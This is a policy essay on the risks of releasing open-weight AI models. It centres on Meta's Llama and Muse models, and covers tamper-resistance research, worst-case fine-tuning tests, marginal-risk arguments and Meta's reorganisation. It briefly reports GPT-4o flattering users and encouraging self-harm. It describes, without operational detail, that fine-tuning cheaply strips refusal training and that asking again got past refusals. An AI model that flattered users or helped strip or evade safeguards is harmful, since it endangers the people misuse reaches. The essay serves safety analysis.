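| Everyone's capability | *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is the winner's lead over the runner-up | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 67% | 83% |

The direction of the effects is informative, though these percentages are not forecasts. More enmity always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. More information usually does too, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes more risks.

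### Where public weights break the model

The race model assumes that losing teams drop out, but a company can lose and still publish its AI model, as Meta did with Llama 4. Suppose ten published models are in use, and each has an independent 1% chance of contributing to a disaster. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, regardless of which one won the race. A weaker model's chance may be much lower than 1% if people can already use stronger ones, but losing the race doesn't reduce it to zero.

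The model also assumes that each team's capability is independent of the others'. When Meta releases Llama's weights, other developers can build on them, so one team's work raises the capability of the rest.

A bigger problem is the assumption that the winner's safety level, *s*, stays where the winner set it. Anyone who has the weights can lower the safety of their own copy. The risk of misuse therefore depends on how unsafe other people can afford to make the model, which the developer's choice affects only indirectly.

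*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption of the theoretical model, that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. This makes sense for a catastrophe that kills everyone. But if a criminal uses a copy of Llama to defraud pensioners, the pensioners lose their money and Meta may never hear about it. Meta therefore has less reason to pay for precautions than a firm in the theoretical model does.

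In the model, each team chooses its safety level only once, a simplification that fits open release better than closed release. A closed developer can launch with weak safeguards and strengthen them the next week, whereas an open developer has only one chance to set them before release.

### What a closed developer can put off

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. It had more than 3 million downloads a month, and OpenAI could not have recalled those copies. Launching a closed model a few weeks before testing is finished is careless,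 but the company can usually limit the damage. Doing the same with an open model is much more serious, because if later tests find a problem, the company can only warn people who already have copies.

Filters are separate from a model's weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. If a closed model sometimes answers dangerous questions, its developer can block most of those answers with a filter, so gaps in the model's own training may be fairly minor. The same gaps are serious in an open model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports safety results with and without Meta's Llama Guard filter. The results without it are the better guide to what a malicious user gets, though they still describe a model with its refusal training intact.

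Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a model-level safeguard, and people with the weights can train it away. For a closed developer, testing only the version it sells may be enough, particularly if customers can't fine-tune it. An open developer that tests only the version it publishes misses the versions other people will make. Some will make them by accident, since fine-tuning a model on harmless text can also weaken its refusals.

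The developer also cannot watch what people do with an open model. If the developer of a closed model misses a form of misuse before launch, it may notice it later in its logs and ban the accounts responsible. So an incomplete list of threats is a less serious failing for a closed model than for an open one. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

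Some omissions are worse for a closed model. Weak protection against theft is the clearest case, because a thief who copies the weights escapes every filter and account ban the company relies on. Once Meta has decided to publish a model, a thief gains only a few weeks' head start. Theft still matters before that decision, since the tests might show that Meta should keep the model private. Failing to monitor users or maintain filters is also a serious lapse for a closed developer, but an open developer can do little or none of this outside its own products.

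### The same flaw in two models

The numbers in this example are invented. Two companies launch equally capable models with the same flaw, which lets people get help with a type of fraud that the models should refuse. Criminals use the flaw 1,000 times a month in each model, and researchers discover it after two months.

The closed company fixes its model the same day, after 2,000 harmful uses. The open company publishes a corrected version just as quickly. Honest businesses switch to it, but the criminals keep the old version because they want the flaw. If they use it at the same rate for two years, the total is 24,000 harmful uses.

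They may gradually move on to better models. If their use of this one falls by 5% every month, the total over two years is about 14,200, still about seven times the closed model's 1,950.

Now suppose another month of testing before launch would have had a one-in-four chance of finding the flaw. By skipping that month, the closed company causes 500 extra harmful uses on average and the open company causes 6,000, so the open company does twelve times as much harm to save the same amount of time.

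Finding the flaw sooner helps only the closed company. If researchers had spotted it after a week, the closed total would have fallen to about 230, and the open total would still have been 24,000. The example overstates the advantage of closed models if criminals who lose access to one switch to an open model.

### How long built-in safeguards last

All of this matters more because developers can't yet build safeguards that nobody can remove, although some last much longer than others.

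Refusal training has done badly in models with released weights. In October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported reducing the largest chat model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200. The model did as well as before on two general tests. Meta's Llama 2 paper had described the model's safety training in detail without discussing the risk that fine-tuning could remove it.

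Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including several Llama models and five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. After attack, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. In a smaller trial, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was no harder to change than the 8-billion one.

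Some defences look strong because testers stop too early. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences on four models, including Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with three settings for each pair. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on the same scale. Still, one defence kept harmful answers low on one model, and some attacks also damaged the model's general abilities. But the developer has to choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then keep attacking it for as long as they like.

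A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and users can't extract it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which they had removed documents related to biological threats. They flagged documents using a list of keywords, and in one version of the filter a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

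The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Models protected only after training withstood less than a tenth as much. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example in a scientific paper. Adding another defence helped here, but no combination withstood every attack. The tests measured textbook-style knowledge, which is only a rough stand-in for the ability to make a weapon.

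Even if a safeguard makes tampering ten times more expensive, the cost can still be small. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that someone with suitable data and skill could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing. In their own study, they removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but at most about $80. Finding the right data may be a bigger obstacle than paying for computing, but filtering does nothing to stop people who already have the data.

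The newest result is more encouraging. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also repeatedly pushed the model away from the unwanted subject while it was learning everything else. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their 1-billion-parameter model needed 20 times as much further training as one protected by filtering alone to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. For their smallest model the figure was only 3 times, so the method may work even better on large models. But the 1-billion-parameter model still needed only 2.1 million tokens of further training, about a ten-thousandth of its original training data.

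Nobody has shown that these methods work at the scale of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Size gives some protection, because running and retraining a very large model takes expensive equipment and expertise. That protection is stronger against a lone amateur than against a government or a well-funded criminal group.

### Testing the worst case

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can modify the model to see how dangerous users could make it. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) criticised the developers of earlier open models, including Llama 3, for estimating harm by how often the published model refused unsafe requests. The general criticism is right, though slightly unfair to Meta, which had also run uplift studies on Llama 3.1.

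Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They made one version of the model that almost never refused requests, and others that were as good as possible at biology or hacking. They did not release any of these versions.

OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could raise the model to the company's "High" risk level, which for biology means the model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It also wanted to know whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

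On OpenAI's biology tests, the altered model scored below o3 on all but one, where it led by one point. o3 is a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, the two scored about the same. The altered model was generally somewhat better at biology than the best open-weight models from other companies, but on most tests one of those models already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to publish. The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

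According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High even after this training, and OpenAI released it.

OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology text in gpt-oss's training data, but the study found that the model did about as well on biology as a similar one trained without that cut. Filtering can therefore give little protection, so a developer needs to test whether it worked.

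This is a far better test than asking the published model dangerous questions and counting refusals. It still gives only an estimate of the risk, not an upper limit, because Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and used fairly simple tools. Attackers will have better methods in two years, and the weights will still be available. The researchers also warned against looking only at marginal risk, because successive releases could each add a little risk and together reach a dangerous level.

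Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues looked at reports on ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, none of them Llama. Six mentioned filtering or selecting data for safety, but only the gpt-oss report described testing deliberately altered versions of the model. The other developers may have run such tests without reporting them. Meta did not run them for Code World Model, the research model it assessed under its framework. An attacker's budget of a few million dollars is small for Meta, so skipping these tests mainly saves it time.

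### Does openness improve safety?

Supporters of open release argue that it makes AI safer because thousands of outsiders can look for problems. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and Z.AI, lists several benefits. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and attack a model as a real adversary would. Some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights. Defenders can run a model on their own computers, which matters to a hospital or a security team that can't send its data to another company. These benefits are real, even though Z.AI publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in the argument.

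Llama has been especially useful for research on safeguards. Hossain and colleagues studied five hardened models, all versions of Llama 3 made by different research groups. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama 3.3 to draw up the keyword list for their filter. Researchers outside Meta also discovered that Llama 2's refusals were easy to remove, which gave every later developer a reason to test for the problem.

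But this research mostly makes future models safer, since a correction to Llama reaches only the people who choose to install it. Open release therefore improves the field's knowledge more reliably than the safety of the released model.

Most of this work also used fairly small models, so researchers could have done much of it if Meta had published its 8-billion-parameter models and kept the largest ones closed. But the most capable models may have problems that small ones don't, and if those models stayed closed, outsiders would have to trust the developer's account of them. Developers could partly address this by giving selected researchers supervised access to the weights, though fewer people would be studying the models, and the developer would choose them.

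The case for releasing weights is strongest when a model is good enough to be worth studying but too weak to be much help in causing a catastrophe. A trailing developer's model is more likely than a leader's to fit that description. Being behind could therefore make open release more reasonable, provided the developer has checked that its model isn't dangerous.

### What a careful open release would require

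A developer that wants to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model must choose its training data before training starts, and should decide at the same time what test result would stop the release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filtering failed, and may then have to start again. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a closed developer could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. An open developer can't restrict who receives the weights, so the version it publishes has to be safe enough for anyone to use.

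Before release, the developer should test the most dangerous versions that a well-funded attacker could plausibly make, including versions with search tools and specialist documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for such worst-case tests but says it is still unclear how to do them rigorously, which is a reason to leave a wider safety margin. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that open-weight developers respond to lower levels of dangerous capability than closed developers do, because they can't add controls after release. Under a framework like Meta's, this would mean treating borderline evidence of uplift as a reason to keep the weights private.

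Casper and colleagues also recommend releasing a model in stages. The developer could first offer the model through its own service, watch for unexpected uses and withdraw the model if necessary, then publish the weights some months later. This would give the developer some of the chances to correct mistakes that it would have with a closed model. It would work only if nobody leaked the weights in the meantime, as someone did with the first LLaMA, so protecting them against theft would matter again until then.

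After release, the developer should publish its test results and help outsiders trace where altered copies go. Researchers are developing hidden marks that identify a model, but common modifications can erase many of them.

A staged release is hard for a trailing developer because a competitive model can become outdated in a few months. Filtering the training data takes little computing power, but the developer has to plan it before knowing how good the model will be or how far ahead its rivals are. If it skips filtering and the worst-case tests go badly, it has to retrain the model or keep it closed.

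## Is an open model harmless if stronger closed models exist?

A trailing developer can argue that it needs fewer precautions than a leader because its model is weaker than models people can already use, so publishing it should give criminals little they don't already have. This marginal-risk argument is the best safety defence of Meta's Llama releases.

### The case for releasing a weaker model

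Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made a careful version of the argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. One of the 25 authors worked at Meta. They accepted that nobody can recall published weights, but judged a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and older tools such as search engines. For example, a model that repeats biology from Wikipedia adds very little risk.

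Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for estimating how much risk an open model adds. Someone worried about phishing emails would first describe the likely attackers, then find out how much phishing already happens and how well spam filters stop it. They would then estimate what an open model adds and how easily the filters could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They said the studies could still be right, but didn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

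They also applied the method to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the new models too, and a company selling a closed model would struggle to tell whether a user looking for flaws was a criminal or an engineer. They found a considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, because people had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular individuals, and many of those models could run on a phone or laptop.

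The low estimate for hacking assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Those assumptions were reasonable in February 2024, but they need rechecking with each generation of models.

NTIA reached a similar position that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), after receiving 332 public comments. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and too little to say that restrictions would never be appropriate. The report's *Background* chapter counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than with other technology or smaller models, and greater than with the weights already in circulation.

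The condition about existing weights makes sense for a government, because a ban can't remove models that people have already downloaded. It makes less sense for a company deciding whether its own model is safe. NTIA itself warned that the existence of other "equally unsafe systems" does not make it wise to publish an unsafe model.

### One model, four answers

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose novices use harmless substitutes to attempt a difficult laboratory procedure that would help someone make a weapon. With the internet and no AI, 5% succeed. With the best closed model, which refuses most of their questions, 8% succeed. With a weaker open model whose refusals someone has trained away, 20% succeed.

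The closed model contains more knowledge than the open one. If its safeguards were off, 40% of the novices would succeed with it. There is also an older open model, and 17% succeed with that one.

| Baseline | Success with baseline | Success with new open model | Uplift in percentage points | Success compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 20% | 15 | 4 times |
| Closed model with safeguards | 8% | 20% | 12 | 2.5 times |
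| Closed model without safeguards | 40% | 20% | −20 | Half |
| Older open model | 17% | 20% | 3 | 1.2 times |

The novices can't use the best closed model at full strength unless they can get around its safeguards. If they can't, it would be accurate but misleading for the developer to say that its own model is only half as useful to an attacker as the closed one.

Suppose a share *p* of novices can defeat the closed model's safeguards. Those novices succeed 40% of the time and the rest 8%, so the overall success rate with the closed model is 8% + 32% × *p*. This equals the open model's 20% when *p* is 37.5%, so the open model raises the average success rate only if *p* is below that.

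The marginal-risk argument therefore depends on how good the leading closed models' safeguards are. Kapoor and colleagues were right that nobody should assume these work well, since users do find ways past them. NTIA said it was unclear how the risk of tricking future closed models into helping with weapons compares with the risk of modifying open ones. A developer that relies on this argument should measure the difference in risk, which a ranking of models by general ability doesn't do.

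### How the baseline can slip

Meta has used several baselines. In its comment to NTIA, it recommended comparing open models with both older technologies and closed models. In the uplift studies for Llama 3.1, it compared people using Llama with people using only the internet.

In version 1.1 of its framework, Meta defined an uplift study as one whose control group has only existing resources, "such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". Meta did not say whether those models should be open or closed, or whether their safeguards should be on. Under this definition, Meta could have reported an uplift of either 12 or 3 points in the example.

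A baseline that includes existing AI models also rises with every release. Suppose the older open model in the example was the fourth in a series from different companies, and each raised novices' success rate by 3 points. A company that considers 5 points significant would approve all four.

| Release | Novices' success rate | Uplift over the previous release | Uplift over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
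| None | 5% | – | – |
| A | 8% | 3 points | 3 points |
| B | 11% | 3 points | 6 points |
| C | 14% | 3 points | 9 points |
| D | 17% | 3 points | 12 points |
| E | 20% | 3 points | 15 points |

Each company can truthfully say that it changed very little, but together they have made novices four times as likely to succeed. If they had all used having no AI as the baseline, the second company would have had to stop. Wallace and colleagues gave a similar warning when they tested gpt-oss for OpenAI. The problem particularly affects trailing developers, because they can nearly always cite somebody else's model.

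Two other parts of version 1.1 could loosen in the same way. Meta listed only catastrophes that were impossible with existing tools and resources. Once another company's model made one possible, Meta could have argued that the catastrophe no longer belonged on the list. Meta's cybersecurity scenarios compared the cost of an AI attack with black-market prices. If criminals start using AI and cut their prices, an attack using a new model would have to be cheaper still to fit the scenario.

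### Does version 2 fix this?

In the April 2026 version, Meta changed the test for its list of catastrophes. A catastrophe now qualifies if people with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI" could not cause it. Another company's release can no longer take a catastrophe off the list, which closes one of the gaps.

But this test only determines which catastrophes Meta looks for, not how it measures a model's contribution to them. Meta's definition of an uplift study still puts "existing AI models" in the control group. Meta could keep a biological attack on its list, run a study against the previous open model, find 3 points of uplift, and still be following its own definitions.

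The new cybersecurity scenarios have a similar weakness. Meta replaced the baseline of black-market prices with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". That sounds like a world without advanced AI, but Meta defines "Frontier AI" as a model that it is developing, so read literally, the baseline could still include everyone else's models. Meta probably didn't intend this, but it should correct the wording.

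Meta's fixed tests are better protection. For two of its three cybersecurity scenarios, Meta gives a model harder tests if it solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges within ten attempts, and provisionally treats it as high risk until those tests are finished. This threshold doesn't change when other companies release models that meet it. For chemical and biological risks, Meta says it compares results with human experts' performance where possible, which is also a fairly stable standard.

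Version 2 therefore prevents some of the slippage, mainly in cybersecurity. The problem remains in uplift studies, which matter most for biological weapons because written questions are a poor test of whether a novice could do the laboratory work.

A good reason to keep existing AI models in these studies is that a real attacker in 2026 has access to them, so a comparison without them exaggerates what one more release would change. Meta could also include a group without AI and publish both results. The comparison with existing models would show how much help this release adds, and the comparison with no AI would show how much has accumulated across releases. This would need more volunteers, but it would make it possible to see small increases adding up.

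### How far behind open models are

The marginal-risk argument also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Researchers measure this lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model, then counting the time between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier.

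Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, so the short lag doesn't mean GLM-5.2 was close to the best model available. A model can be only slightly behind in time but far behind in ability if the leaders have just made a big jump.

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of three months on its general index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. The latest estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from October 2026, covers only hacking and related skills and puts the lag at six to seven months.

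The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested these skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

| Date of estimate | Source | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
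| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | General ability, GLM-5.2 only | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend, because the tests differ. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more reliable than open ones with similar scores, which would make the true lag longer. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't try to get the best possible performance out of them, which would make the lag shorter. Still, every estimate in the table is well under a year.

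### What defenders can do in six months

NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter calls this lag the "policymaking runway". When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, governments can expect open models to gain it later and can use the time in between to act. AISI describes the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

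Six months is enough to repair many flaws, but not to replace the old equipment in a hospital. Defenders also have to get each repair to users quickly. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can study a security fix and work out the flaw before the update reaches users. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Even after defenders had written a repair, an open model could exploit the flaw before users received the update.

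Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both can be right, because a technology company with skilled engineers will benefit from a new defensive tool much sooner than a hospital will.

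### Capability matters more than rank

The most serious objection to the marginal-risk argument is that harm depends on what a model can do, and its rank among other models is a poor measure of that. A model that can guide a novice through making a weapon is dangerous whether it is the best in the world or the tenth best. The fake sexual images show that even a model small enough to run on a phone can do real damage.

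NTIA used such a scale in an example at the end of its 2024 report. Officials would assess how much training someone needs to make a weapon with a model's help, from a specialised doctorate down to no special education, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could do it with materials that any customer can legally buy, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials. NTIA offered this only to show how such decisions might work. A model's position on the scale doesn't depend on how good its competitors are.

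A weaker model can also be more useful to an attacker because it is cheaper. AISI compared DeepSeek's open V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro 28 cents. Someone who wants to attack thousands of badly protected targets may prefer the cheaper model, especially since nobody can close their account. AISI got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

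The strength of the marginal-risk argument therefore depends on whether the leaders' models are dangerous without their safeguards. In July 2024, Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3.1, which was close to the frontier. If the best models can't help much with an attack, a slightly weaker one can't either.

By 2026 this reasoning was much weaker, at least for hacking. That April, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in ability, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open models trail the leaders by six months, they will reach the same abilities around October, without dependable safeguards. A trailing developer could still truthfully say that stronger closed models existed, but its release would let people use those abilities unmonitored for the first time.

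### If Chinese developers release anyway

Supporters of open release reply that Chinese companies already publish strong models, so an American company that withholds a similar one gives up the benefits of openness without stopping anyone. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American comparison models did.

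The reply is strong when the new model is no better than existing open models at anything dangerous. Llama 4 Maverick was roughly level with DeepSeek's V3 overall and worse at coding, so it probably gave hackers little new. This is harder to say about biological weapons, because Meta published no results.

The reply is weaker when the withheld model is better than existing open models. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave Meta's Muse Spark 155.1 points on its general index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models on the list. The margins of error overlap, so Muse Spark may not have been better. If the 3.5-point difference was real, publishing Muse Spark's weights would have closed nearly half of the average 8-point gap between open and closed models.

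Even then, a Chinese developer would probably have caught up soon, so withholding the model would only have given defenders more time. Suppose they would otherwise have six months between the first closed model with some ability and the first open one. A company that published an equivalent model after three months would halve that time. Keeping the extra three months could prevent a lot of harm if defenders used them to repair flaws, but would only postpone that harm if they did nothing.

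Every developer can give the same reply. Z.ai can point to the company that makes Kimi, that company to DeepSeek, and all of them to Meta. If everyone reasons this way, no company's restraint seems worthwhile, although they would all be safer if they held back together. NTIA said that restrictions on weights would depend in significant part on international agreement, and recommended that the US government prioritize such cooperation. Yet The Next Web reported in August 2026 that even the White House's voluntary reviews of hacking risk had so far covered certain closed frontier models but no open ones.

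## Why did Meta rebuild its AI organisation and close its best models?

After Llama 4, Meta went a year without releasing a new flagship model. In May 2025 it postponed Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model. Press reports said staff doubted the model was enough of an improvement to release. The next flagship, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. A new team had built it, and nobody outside Meta could download it.

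### A new team

Zuckerberg started asking for advice within weeks of the Llama 4 launch. The people he called included Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Wang followed the call with a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang recommended having a few very good researchers rather than a large team, and being willing to start from scratch.

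In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI and made Wang its first chief AI officer, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. It then tried to hire leading researchers from its competitors. Some pay packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Zuckerberg later described the aftermath of Llama 4 as the scariest moment, because he had thought Meta was on track. According to Long Yue's *扎克伯格谈Muse* ("Zuckerberg on Muse"), he blamed the way he had organised the Llama team. He had hundreds of people or more working in parallel, as Meta did for Instagram's recommendations and its advertising, but he said a language model needs a small group working closely together.

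Zuckerberg's diagnosis is plausible. Engineers can improve an advertising system in many small, separate steps and test each one on real users, whereas a large language model depends on a few very expensive training runs, and a bad choice about the data can spoil everyone else's work. But he was speaking in September 2026, after Muse had succeeded, when it was easier to be sure of the diagnosis.

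Meta kept shrinking the old organisation. In October 2025 it cut about 600 jobs from its AI units but spared the core team of new recruits. A month later Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013, said he was leaving to start a company. LeCun had been Meta's best-known advocate of publishing research openly.

Meta didn't cut its budget as the team got smaller. It spent $72.2 billion on data centres, chips and other capital investment in 2025, and expects to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. In *Muse Wonder*, an interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing something like $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before anyone had seen the new models. Wang said that Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times around then to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". This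 financial pressure gives Meta a strong reason to release its next model on time, regardless of the test results.

### The July 2025 letter

A month after setting up the new lab, Zuckerberg published *Personal Superintelligence*, the letter in which he said Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. The letter is mostly about his wish for everyone to have an AI that knows them well and helps with their own goals, which he contrasted with companies that want to automate all valuable work centrally.

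In the letter's four-sentence passage on openness, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta should share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, and that building a free society still meant empowering people as much as possible. Nolan pointed out that a year earlier Zuckerberg had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". In the new letter he promised to share the *benefits*, which Meta can do through an app without publishing any weights.

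He didn't say which risks worried him or what sort of model would be too dangerous to release. He also didn't mention the Frontier AI Framework, in which Meta had promised six months earlier not to release high-risk models. The letter therefore added no new rule, but it left Meta free to keep a model closed without explaining why.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 in its Meta AI app and website, and gave a few selected developers a private preview. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its training system, including model design and data selection. Meta claimed the new system could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation.

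To get that figure, Meta trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a curve relating performance to computation. It then used the curve to estimate how much computation the new methods would need to match Maverick's performance. This is a standard way to compare training methods, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison because Meta has not published the new methods.

Meta also admitted that Muse Spark was weaker at programming and at long autonomous tasks. It worked on these weaknesses in three updates over the summer. In July, with version 1.1, it began selling access to developers, which *Meta Sparks A Price War* describes as Meta's first paid access to its models. Version 1.3 followed at the start of September.

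On 8 September Meta launched an assistant called Muse. Each user's Muse has its own computer in Meta's data centres, where it can log in to websites, buy things and keep working after the user leaves. It is supposed to ask before it pays for something or sends private information. People downloaded the app more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks.

Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October. Zuckerberg told the Financial Times that Meta had now reached the frontier (Forlini, 2026, *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*).

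Meta was more careful with its benchmark results than it had been with Llama 4. *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) describes the model card, which compares Muse Wonder Full with one OpenAI model and two from Anthropic. Meta's model came first on a test of legal work and on two long programming tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Meta's model on other tests, including one in which a model must rebuild a complete program, where it scored 70.5% to Meta's 59%. Meta warned that its competitors' models might not have performed at their best in its tests, and that one of the programming tests it won was not a controlled comparison.

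### How far behind was Meta?

Epoch AI's general index is the easiest way to compare Meta's open and closed models, because it puts models from different years on one scale. The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes more recent results, but it keeps making its index harder, so a model's gap to the leader is more useful than its score. Muse Spark scored 52 at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026), but by July the same model scored 43. Maverick scored 49 when it came out and 18 on the version of the index on which Muse Spark scored 52.

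Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) and *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) give the summer's gaps. The latest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) and Vals AI's *Vals Index* (2026), which tests models on professional work.

| Date | Meta's model | Score | Leading model | Score | Gap | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 1 | Epoch AI |
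| December 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 129 | OpenAI's o1 | 143 | 14 | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 133 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145 | 12 | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 155 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 9 | Artificial Analysis |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 61 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 5 | Artificial Analysis |
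| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 2 | Artificial Analysis |
| Late October to November 2026 | Muse Wonder | 44 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 14 | Artificial Analysis, harder version |
| November 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 65 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 70 | 5 | Vals AI |

Meta fell behind before it released Llama 4. In July 2024 its best model was about level with the leader. By December OpenAI had released o1, a reasoning model, and the gap was 14 points. Llama 4 Maverick, which was not a reasoning model, narrowed the gap only slightly. Meta intended Behemoth to be the large Llama 4 model, and Epoch AI estimates that training Maverick took about a seventeenth of the computation used for Llama 3.1 405B.

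Maverick reached a level that OpenAI's o1-preview had passed about seven months earlier, and its margin of error didn't overlap with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Muse Spark was about two months behind on the same measure, and may have been closer, because its margin of error overlaps with the leader's.

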